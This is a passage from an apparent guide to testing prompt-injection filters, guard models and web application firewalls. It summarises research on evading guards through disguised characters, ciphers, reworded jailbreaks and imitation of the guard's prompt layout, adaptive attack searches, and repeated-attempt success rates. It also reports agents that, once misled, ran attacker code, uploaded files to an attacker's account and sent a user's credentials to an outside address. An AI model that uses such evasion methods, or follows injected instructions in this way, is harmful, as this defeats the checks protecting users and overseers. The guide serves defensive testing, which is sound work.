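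In the experiment described earlier, using Protect AI's scores to attack Microsoft's filter modestly raised the average miss rate for injections across the eight methods, from 63.8% to 70.0%. The highest rate for any single method rose only from 70.0% to 73.1%, so an attacker who used the best method would have gained less. The paper reports the gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the differences in percentage points.

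Four of the five researchers work for Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI and so benefits from evidence that filters fail. They reported their findings to the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, and at least one of the products has changed since. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta advises developers to move to the new version of Prompt Guard. Meta says it changed how the model splits text into tokens to help it resist attacks that add spaces or break up words. It also reports that, on a private benchmark, detection of English jailbreaks rose from 21.2% to 97.5% with thresholds set for 1% false positives. The benchmark doesn't test disguised attacks, so it doesn't show how many of Hackett and colleagues' changes the new version withstands.

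The old version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, remains in use. In September 2026, its Hugging Face page listed about 4.5 million downloads over an unstated period. Protect AI had replaced version 1 of its detector by the time of the test, and Microsoft's online filter may have changed since then.

### Fifteen guard models at the Joint Research Centre

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether guard models still recognise harmful requests after similar changes. *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) compares 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral 7B, a general model instructed to act as a guard, using 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. The changes were typing errors, disguised keywords, ciphers and "veiled expressions", which are euphemisms and hints that the researchers wrote by hand. They also tried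 four kinds of published jailbreak.

The study is particularly useful because it includes safe prompts. The table compares Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard model at the time, with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B.

| Change | Llama Guard: unsafe missed | Llama Guard: safe flagged | Granite Guardian: unsafe missed | Granite Guardian: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
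| Mixed typing errors | 8% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| Vowels removed from keywords | 22% | 2% | 0% | 49% |
| Letters replaced by similar symbols | 10% | 21% | 0% | 92% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Numeric character codes | 71% | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Veiled expressions | 32% | not tested | 6% | not tested |

The four Granite Guardian models performed best on unsafe prompts with typing errors and disguised keywords, missing at most 7% even if an attacker picked the most effective variant of each prompt. But they achieved this partly by flagging oddly written text regardless of its meaning. They flagged 92% to 99% of safe prompts when letters were replaced by similar symbols. Their results on veiled expressions are better evidence that they can detect unsafe prompts, because those prompts contain ordinary words. They missed 3% to 9% of them, while the others missed 21% to 51%.

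Among the simple changes, ciphers reduced detection the most. When the attacker chose the best of three ciphers for each prompt, 12 of the 15 models missed every unsafe request. The results for safe prompts show that the guards usually couldn't decode the text. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B allowed every Morse code prompt, safe or unsafe, while an older and smaller Granite Guardian flagged them all. An application could sensibly block all enciphered text if its customers have no reason to send it, but the detection rate for enciphered attacks would then reflect that policy rather than the guard's ability to decode the text.

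The published jailbreaks were at least as effective. Unsafe requests disguised as programming tasks evaded Llama Guard 3 8B in 87 of 100 cases when the attacker picked the best version for each. Adding one specially chosen token to a request got it past the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average, but finding the token requires repeated feedback from the guard, which the next section covers.

Bassani and Sanchez also reworded a jailbreak that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. One of the Granite Guardian models caught every harmful request in the original wording but missed 98% of them in the new wording when the attacker chose the best scene. It also flagged every safe request in the original wording, so it had probably learned to recognise that wording during training. Testers should therefore reword well-known jailbreaks before using them to judge a guard.

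The unsafe prompts are few and in English. They are also unusually blatant, so the guards might do worse with subtler requests. The researchers say a good score doesn't show general robustness. They measured only the guards' verdicts, not whether a main model would answer the altered requests.

### When a guard assesses the wrong passage

A guard must identify which part of its input to judge. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studied guards that receive a safety question and the text under inspection in one plain-text prompt. If the text imitates that prompt's layout, the guard may assess a harmless passage the attacker added. The harmful request then reaches the main model unchanged.

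Kanwat first tested Shieldstral, a small guard model from Mistral AI, on 75 harmful requests that it normally flagged. The attack got all 75 through. Adding a sentence that told the guard to disregard the request got none through, so persuasion doesn't explain the result. In a smaller follow-up, the guard flagged every request when the added passage was harmful, which suggests that it was classifying that passage. Across five guards, the most effective attack for each got at least 93% of flagged requests through, although other weaknesses contributed on some guards.

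Kanwat then retrained Shieldstral to rate a text as at least as harmful as its most harmful part. On types of attack that weren't in its training data, the miss rate fell from 75.0% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another. The guard still classified ordinary text about as well as before, though the test was too small to rule out a modest decline.

This result covers only one guard, short English documents and one position of the added passage. An attacker who used the retrained guard's scores to search for weaknesses still got 47 of 50 requests through, usually by moving the passage. The percentages also exclude harmful requests that the guard misses without any attack, which for Shieldstral were about half of the harmful requests in the main sample. Retraining another guard, Llama Guard 3 1B, had a worse side effect. It then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained an imitation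 of the prompt and a harmless passage, up from 2.4%.

Ordinary FAQs, forms and chat logs also contain labels followed by text, so the harmless set should include them. The tester should also use the guard's exact prompt template, because a test that sends only the bare text could miss this weakness.

### Cleaning the text before inspection

The usual remedy for disguised characters is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the filter inspects it. It deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes with the letters they imitate and converts variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. NFKC, a standard form defined by Unicode, converts these variants but leaves look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", unchanged.

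Normalisation can work very well on the changes it is designed for. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested it with detectors of AI-written text, which are vulnerable to the same disguises. After an attacker inserted invisible characters, one detector misclassified 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written. Normalisation reduced this to 1.0% and restored 97% of documents exactly. The paper argues that such attacks have high success rates mostly because the text wasn't normalised. If so, a company that adds this step may see far fewer missed attacks than Hackett and colleagues did.

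More thorough cleaning isn't always better. The same study compared a short table of 47 look-alike pairs with Unicode's full list. The full list replaced 98.0% of the disguised characters and the short table 61.8%, but the full list didn't restore detection. It also caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more unaltered human text, while the short table caused this in none.

Cleaning characters does not counter attacks that use synonyms, euphemisms or unfamiliar languages, or that are spread through a long text. Encoded text needs a separate decoding step. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make purchases, a scanner caught look-alike and invisible characters but missed instructions in two common encodings. Kanwat found that 88% to 93% of attacks still got through when the inspected text was escaped or fenced off to stop it from imitating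 the guard's prompt.

The costs are greatest for multilingual applications, because a character that serves as a disguise in English may be necessary in another language:

- Look-alike letters. Replacing every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin one damages ordinary Russian text. A safer rule changes letters only in words that mix alphabets, though it misses words written entirely in look-alikes.
- Invisible characters. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes software for cleaning scanned books, notes that zero-width spaces can mark places for word or line breaks in Thai, Myanmar, Khmer and Japanese. Persian uses a different invisible character to control how letters join.
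- Accents and vowel signs. The cleaning procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, removes marks attached to letters. In German this turns "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), and in Thai it would delete some of the vowels.

Replacing normalisation with rules for suspicious text can cause the same trouble. Kanwat tried a detector with a fixed list of English labels, and it missed 97.2% of attacks in a set with Spanish labels and 88.4% in a set with Chinese labels. It also made the guard flag 58.6% of harmless texts with a similar layout. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes flagging text that breaks into unusually short tokens, since disguised words often do. This needs little computation, but text in languages that are rare in a tokenizer's training data also breaks into short tokens. Using one threshold for all languages would therefore probably be unfair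 to speakers of those languages.

A company also has to decide which version of the text the model receives. If the filter inspects a cleaned copy and the model gets the original, cleaning can hide an attack from the filter. For example, an attacker may write a whole instruction in invisible characters, which cleaning would delete from the filter's copy but the model might still read. Passing the cleaned text to both avoids this but may damage what customers wrote. A compromise is to send the original to the model, have the filter inspect both versions, and treat long runs of invisible characters as suspicious in themselves.

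Developers who train their own filter may not want to clean the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that doing so removed disguised examples the detector could have learned from, whereas cleaning text only during inspection was an effective defence.

For the lamp shop, cautious cleaning would remove zero-width spaces, convert full-width letters and correct look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. It would keep umlauts and Polish letters. The shop should run its disguised attacks, its harmless messages in each language and its mixed-script texts with cleaning on and off.

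## Testing with attackers who adapt and try repeatedly

A fixed test uses the same disguised attacks whether or not the filter catches them, but a real attacker who sees one attempt fail can write a better one. An adaptive test imitates this, so its result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as on the filter.

### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes an attack, scores the result, selects the most promising versions and updates them. For the shop's assistant, the loop might run like this:

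1. Propose. The attacker writes one or more versions of an attack on a single goal, such as refunding a particular order to the attacker's card.
2. Observe. The tester runs each version through the complete application and gives the attacker only the feedback that the test plan allows.
3. Revise. The attacker changes the versions that came closest, or abandons them and starts again.
4. Stop. The loop ends when an attack reaches the goal or the budget of attempts runs out. The tester records the number of attempts and moves to the next goal.

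Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, a paper about a guard that grades prompts on a numerical scale, give a formal version. In round *e*, the attacker computes a query from the goal *G* and the history *h* of earlier replies:

*P*ₑ = *A*(*G*, *h*ₑ₋₁), for at most *E* rounds

In a fixed test, earlier rounds do not affect the next query. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reply that reaches the user is harmful, so a query that the guard blocks uses up a round without succeeding.

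Nasr and colleagues used both people and three kinds of program as attackers. One kind of program uses a model's weights to calculate which tokens to change. A well-known version takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find 20 tokens, and Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable against language models. Another kind trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that work. The researchers gave that model the part of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

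The third kind is a search in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and a second rates the results from 1 to 10. The ratings are necessary because almost every early attempt may fail, and a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

An attacking program can also learn to raise its score without achieving the goal. In a test where the attacker had to make the model print a set phrase, the attacking model raised its score by repeating the phrase many times. A tester should therefore use the score only to guide the search, and count an attack as successful only if it achieves the goal.

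### Setting the budget and reporting the result

The budget should reflect how many attempts a real attacker could make. The shop might ban someone after 20 suspicious reviews, which limits the attempts on the live system. But that person could first practise on their own account with the same vendor, or on their own computer if the filter is an open model, and post only the reviews that worked best. The test plan therefore needs two budgets, for example 500 practice attempts and 20 live ones for each order.

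After a certain point, more attempts in the same run add little. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800 queries for each goal, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Because results varied a lot between runs, they expect several independent runs to do considerably better than one. A tester with 800 queries could split them into four runs of 200.

A report on the shop's assistant might contain the following (the results are invented):

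| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goals | 50 wrongful refunds, each for a different order |
| Attacker | a search program, with the models it uses |
| Knowledge and feedback | the filter's design; whether it blocked the text; the assistant's reply |
| Budget | 100 attempts for each goal, in two runs of 50 |
| Goals reached after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 1, 4 and 10 |
| The same with the filter off | 9, 21 and 30 |
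| Cost | model fees and staff hours |
| False-positive rate | measured at the threshold used in the attack |

The attacker reached 10 of 50 goals, or 20%. The sample size is 50 even if the attacker made thousands of attempts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 33%. When the filter is off, the tester should start a new search for each goal, because replaying only the attacks developed against the filter would underestimate how vulnerable the unprotected assistant is.

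### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 defences. Papers or developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% to 98% of the time.

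Another three defenses train the model itself to resist attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised this to 96%. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't prepare a model for attacks written in response to the training.

The defences MELON and Data Sentinel both depend on a secret. MELON runs the model twice. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. The attacking model found text that passed this check but redirected the application to a different task, which the application performed with over 80% accuracy.

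The remaining four are filters. The table gives AgentDojo results for two main models. "Queries" is the median number of queries the search needed to reach a goal, excluding goals it never reached. "Useful tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attacks | Search | Queries | Useful tasks | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attacks | Search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
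| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 0% | 56% | 76 |

The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, but the search reached 75% of its goals on the same unprotected model. A tester who ran only the fixed attacks would conclude that all four filters blocked every attack and that the model didn't need one.

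PIGuard provided the most protection, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could complete with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompt Guard barely affected useful work and stopped few of the attacks, though it raised the median number of queries they needed from 13 to 21. Nasr and colleagues gave the search each filter's score as well as its verdict, so an attacker who sees only "blocked" would probably need more queries.

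Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues think a filter that flagged such text would also flag many ordinary business messages. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks.

The headline figure of over 90% doesn't apply to every model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search achieved between 47% and 81% of its goals, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise those rates. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so their results are evidence that the original tests were too weak, but are a poor basis for ranking the defences.

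### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo, and they beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed the injections, which few real attackers can do, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. Most of that difference arises because the contest result combines many people's attempts, while the search result comes from one run of one program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A company that can't hire a crowd could reasonably run a search first and then have one or two skilled people work on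 the goals it fails to reach.

In the contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the Prompt Guard filter (23.8% of submissions) than without it (9.3%). The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded short injections, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions, each of which could count as another success. Different people may also have tried the challenges with and without the filter. Measuring the share of goals reached within a given number of attempts avoids the repeated counting, because each goal counts only once.

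### DARWIN's attacks on 2026 models and guards

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Qi and colleagues tested newer ones with DARWIN-Attack, a program that maintains a pool of 200 jailbreak strategies. If one strategy fails, the program applies another on top of it and learns which strategies work well in sequence. It also revises strategies that fail and collects new ones from public sources.

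The table shows results for harmful requests from HarmBench, with a limit of 60 queries per request. The last column gives the best result among six other attack programs with the same limit.

| Target | Success rate | Average queries | Best other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.7% | 2.4 | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.7% | 18.4 | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.0% | 15.9 | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2% | 28.2 | 36.2% |
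| Qwen3Guard | 99.7% | 2.7 | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 99.2% | 3.7 | 82.7% |

The last two targets are guards, and both failed after about three queries on average. An attack on a guard succeeded if the guard labelled a disguised request safe even though the request kept its harmful purpose. Qi and colleagues attacked the guards and the main models separately, so the bypass rate for a guard and a model together could be well below the rate for either alone.

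For the main models, an attack counted as successful if another model, GPT-4o, judged that the reply was harmful and served the attacker's goal. GPT-5.5's replies averaged only 0.53 on a separate harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that many of the successful attacks got incomplete help.

The average query count includes requests on which the attack failed. If each failure on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 60 queries, successful attacks averaged about 19 queries, compared with 28 overall. Nasr and colleagues leave failures out of their medians, so the two papers' query counts aren't directly comparable.

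Adaptation appears to account for much of DARWIN-Attack's success. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a simpler program that picked at random from 200 strategies succeeded 25.2% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the simpler program's strategies all came from external sources and may have been weaker to begin with.

### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

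1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. But a 0.1% average can also come from a few weak targets among many strong ones. Suppose 5% of targets are vulnerable, and each attempt on a vulnerable target has a 2% chance of success. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1% (5% × 2%), but the chance of success within 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target is 5% × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or 4.3%.

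| Attempts on each target | Every target has a 0.1% chance | Only 5% of targets are vulnerable, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.0% |

The two systems look the same in a test with one attempt per target, and nearly the same with ten. After 1,000 attempts, an attacker has broken most of the targets in the first system but only the vulnerable 5% in the second. The owner of the second system would do best to find and fix those targets. In the shop, they might all be reviews that reach the model through one badly designed page.

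The independence formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Learning raises the true success rate above the formula's result, while differences between targets lower it. In the attack on Data Sentinel, the attacking model's scores stayed low at first, then rose sharply once it found a few attacks that partly worked. No formula based on the first attempt could have predicted this, so testers have to measure the success rate at the number of attempts they care about.

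An attacker who doesn't care which target they compromise has an easier task. One attempt on each of 10,000 targets would produce about ten successes in either system.

### Published results for repeated attempts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. For Claude Opus 4.7, its *How we contain Claude across products* gives a rate of roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a test from the security company Gray Swan. The table adds figures for an older model from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for newer models from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column applies the independence formula to the rate for one attempt.

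| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The rates for Opus 4.5 are far from what independent attempts would produce. They closely fit a simple model in which 63% of targets were vulnerable and each attempt on those succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. The fit doesn't prove that the other 37% are safe, since a different kind of attack might work on them.

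Rounding alone may explain the gap for Opus 4.7. A true rate from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, and at those rates the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 4.9% to 13.9%, a range that includes the reported 5% to 6%.

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a different Gray Swan benchmark than the figure for Opus 4.7, so Opus 5's higher rate for one attempt in the table doesn't mean that it is less secure than Opus 4.7. On the benchmark used for Opus 5, according to Schneier, the best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%.

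The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate for new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as 2.3%.

Buyers can't always get such figures. VentureBeat compared what three developers had published about earlier models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.2 included results on prompt injection but didn't show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors but gave no absolute success rates for repeated attempts. A buyer who receives a single percentage should ask how many attempts it covers.

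### A perfect score and a later attack

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. In its auto mode, an automated check reviews each action before the agent takes it, so the user doesn't have to approve every one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when it blocks one, the agent looks for another approach.

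Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop attacks through malicious software packages.

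The 720 attempts are ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.42% for *n* = 720 and 4.2% for *n* = 72. Because runs of the same scenario may not be independent, 4.2% is the safer figure for a buyer who wants to know about new scenarios.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that a second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warned that these samples are small. With three successes in five runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

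Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs estimated how often a set of prepared attacks works, while Rehberger looked for one that worked. Finding one working attack does not show how common such attacks are, but one is enough for an attacker, who can reuse it.

The two also tested different things. In a later note to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent was misled by its surroundings and never followed malicious instructions from a website. The attacker's code still ran, so the attack would have counted in a test plan with the goal "run code of the attacker's choice", but not in one that counted only prompt injections.

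### Whether a filter can be a security boundary

A security boundary is a barrier, such as the separation between two customers' accounts, that should hold however often an attacker tries to cross it. Willison has long objected to guardrails because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

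Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went further in 2026, arguing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible attack. If he is right, vendors can't honestly promise complete protection, and patching bypasses one at a time will never achieve it. But proving that a bypass exists doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find it, or whether it would do any damage. The damage depends on what the application allows the model to do.

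The main argument for filters is that they make attacks take more effort. Anthropic tested its protections for browser use with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with an improved set of safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

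Filters can also be better than the people they replace. In a study for Anthropic that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code while it asked them to approve its actions. When the researchers swapped in a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison accepts that auto mode did better than the testers, but points out that it would still have let 11% through. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could cause harm.

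Anthropic largely agrees with him on this. *How we contain Claude across products* says that protection in the model will never be completely effective and needs other defenses alongside it. In one internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Limiting which files the agent could read, or which addresses it could contact, would have stopped the theft regardless of the prompt.

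Some designs make certain attacks impossible by having the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their tests because an injection can't add an action to a finished plan. Such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, so the shop could use this design to look up an order but not to do whatever a customer's email asks.

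Hard limits can also fail to stop attacks. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file got the agent to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service, even though the limit worked as Anthropic had built it. Testers should therefore attack the permissions as persistently as they attack the filter, and check everything an attacker could do through an approved address or tool.

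Whether the shop can rely on a filter depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. Suppose attackers make 500 attempts a month and 2% succeed. If ordinary code limits each refund to £40, the shop loses at most about £400 a month and may prefer that to annoying its customers with a stricter filter. Without the limit, one success could cost as much as the largest order on record. No leak of customers' home addresses is acceptable, so the assistant should have no access to other customers' records, and an attack that gets past the filter then can't expose them.

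### Retesting after a fix

After a vendor fixes a bypass, the tester should first replay the old attacks. If an attack sometimes fails by chance, the tester needs to replay it several times. An attack that worked in half of its runs would fail a single replay half the time even if the fix did nothing, but it would fail five in a row only about 3% of the time.

Passing this check means the filter now stops attacks the vendor already knew about. The tester then gives the attacker a new budget equal to the first. The attacker should know about the fix and start some runs from scratch and others from the old attacks, because a small change to an old attack may be enough to get past the filter, as it usually was against Kanwat's retrained guard.

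Suppose the vendor of the shop's filter fixes the weaknesses behind the ten wrongful refunds, and none of the ten old attacks works any more. The attacker then gets 100 new attempts per goal and achieves 8 of the 50 goals. The confidence interval for this success rate (8% to 29%) overlaps heavily with the earlier one (11% to 33%), so the shop has little evidence that the filter is any safer.

Fixes can also improve protection against new attacks. Qi and colleagues repeatedly trained their guard on attacks from DARWIN-Attack, a program that added strategies as the training went on. They left some families of attack out of the training. Those attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the program had 50 strategies and 26% when it had 200. When the program was kept at 50 strategies, the rate was still 49% at the end of training. The later guards also remained resistant to earlier versions of the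 program.

A tester can measure the same thing by withholding some of the successful attacks from the vendor. Of the ten attacks on the shop, the tester could send the vendor five and keep the rest secret, with attacks that use the same technique in the same group. If the fix stops the first five but not the others, the vendor has probably patched individual attacks without correcting the underlying weakness.

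The shop should include the harmless set in every retest and adjust the new version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate as before. It should also retest when the main model changes, even if the filter hasn't, because attacks that failed against the old model may work on the new one.

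## Testing web application firewalls in front of language-model applications

A company that adds an assistant to its website often already has a WAF there. The WAF still has to stop SQL injection and similar attacks on the website, and its vendor may say it also protects the assistant. Testers can check the website's protection by replaying recorded requests, a method much older than language models. The assistant's protection needs another kind of test, because a model can turn ordinary language into a harmful request behind the WAF.

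### The replay test

The tester needs a collection of legitimate requests, a collection of attacks and a dummy website behind the WAF.

1. Number every request and have the dummy website log the numbers it receives. A number missing from the log belongs to a request that the WAF stopped. An error page is weaker evidence, because the website can produce one too.
2. Confirm that the WAF is in blocking mode and that ordinary requests get through.
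3. Replay both collections at the default settings, then calculate the detection rate and the false-positive rate.
4. Repeat with both collections at every strictness level.

If the website has an assistant, both collections should include chat requests in the exact format the website sends. Chat is hard for a WAF to filter because customers can write anything. For example, "Please select a lamp from the kitchen range where the price is under £50" contains three SQL keywords in the order an SQL query uses them. Some attacks should also go in the message field, since a WAF may treat text there differently from the same text in a web address.

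### Check Point's comparison

The security company Check Point runs a large replay test every year that includes a product it sells, CloudGuard WAF. *WAF Comparison Project 2026* (2026) reports the December 2025 test, which sent 1,040,242 legitimate requests and about 74,000 attacks through each product. Check Point staff had recorded the legitimate requests while signing up, searching, filling carts and uploading files on 692 real websites, 404 of them shops. The attacks came from a public collection and included SQL injection, command execution and cross-site scripting, which makes a visitor's browser run the attacker's code. None were prompt injections, so the results don't show how well the products protect an assistant from them.

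Check Point ranks the products by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of legitimate requests allowed) ÷ 2

Check Point's announcement, *WAF Security Test Results 2026*, refers to 14 vendors. But the fuller list in *Best WAF Solutions in 2026*, from Check Point's open-source project open-appsec, has 14 configurations from about ten vendors.

| Product and settings | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Balanced accuracy |
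|---|---|---|---|
| CloudGuard (Check Point), critical | 99.5% | 0.56% | 99.5% |
| CloudGuard, default | 99.6% | 0.99% | 99.3% |
| NGINX App Protect (F5), default | 91.0% | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| BIG-IP Advanced WAF (F5) | 79.0% | 2.9% | 88.1% |
| AWS WAF with F5's rules | 80.4% | 6.1% | 87.2% |
| AWS WAF | 79.9% | 6.0% | 86.9% |
| ModSecurity, an open-source WAF | 92.3% | 18.6% | 86.8% |
| NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.9% | 25.4% | 86.3% |
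| Cloudflare | 63.5% | 0.06% | 81.7% |
| FortiWeb (Fortinet) | 70.1% | 21.4% | 74.4% |
| Azure WAF (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 54.4% | 71.6% |
| Cloud Armor (Google) | 91.0% | 57.0% | 67.0% |
| Barracuda | 34.3% | 18.2% | 58.1% |
| Imperva (data from the previous test) | 12.0% | 0.009% | 56.0% |

The two rows for NGINX App Protect show why testers repeat the legitimate requests at each level. The strict policy catches 7 percentage points more of the attacks but blocks almost nine times as many legitimate requests.

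Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, which suits few websites. It ranks ModSecurity above Cloudflare, but if a shop received 50,000 legitimate requests a day, ModSecurity would block about 9,300 of them and Cloudflare would block 30. If one request in a thousand were an attack, about 51% of the requests Cloudflare blocked would be real attacks, compared with 15% for CloudGuard at its critical setting and 0.5% for ModSecurity. However, Cloudflare missed more than a third of the attacks.

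The false-positive rates are for a newly installed, untuned product. An operator whose WAF blocked half of all legitimate traffic would soon switch off the rules responsible. The rates are also less precise than one would expect from a million requests, because a single rule triggered by something in every request from a large shop could cause thousands of errors.

CloudGuard's lead is large but might be smaller on new attacks. Check Point chose the attacks, taking most of them from a public collection, and says most have been known for a long time. CloudGuard uses machine learning, so its developers could have trained it on the same attacks or close copies, though Check Point doesn't say in the report that they did. Check Point has published the test tool and both collections, so a competitor or buyer can rerun the test with their own attacks. Buyers should read the full report before relying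 on the announcement, in which Check Point claims the lowest false-positive rate, though Cloudflare's was lower, and gives Imperva's detection rate as 97%, probably a misprint for 11.97%.

Imperva's result is old because its WAF stopped inspecting the test traffic. open-appsec reports that, soon after the 2026 test began, the WAF started redirecting every request, legitimate or not, to a non-existent address with "checkpoint" and "waftest" in its name. The project concluded that someone had configured Imperva's service to recognise the test tool. Testers can make their tool harder to recognise by using ordinary browser headers and several network addresses. They also need to send legitimate requests from the same tool, because a WAF that blocks everything from the tool would otherwise appear to detect every attack.

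### Long requests

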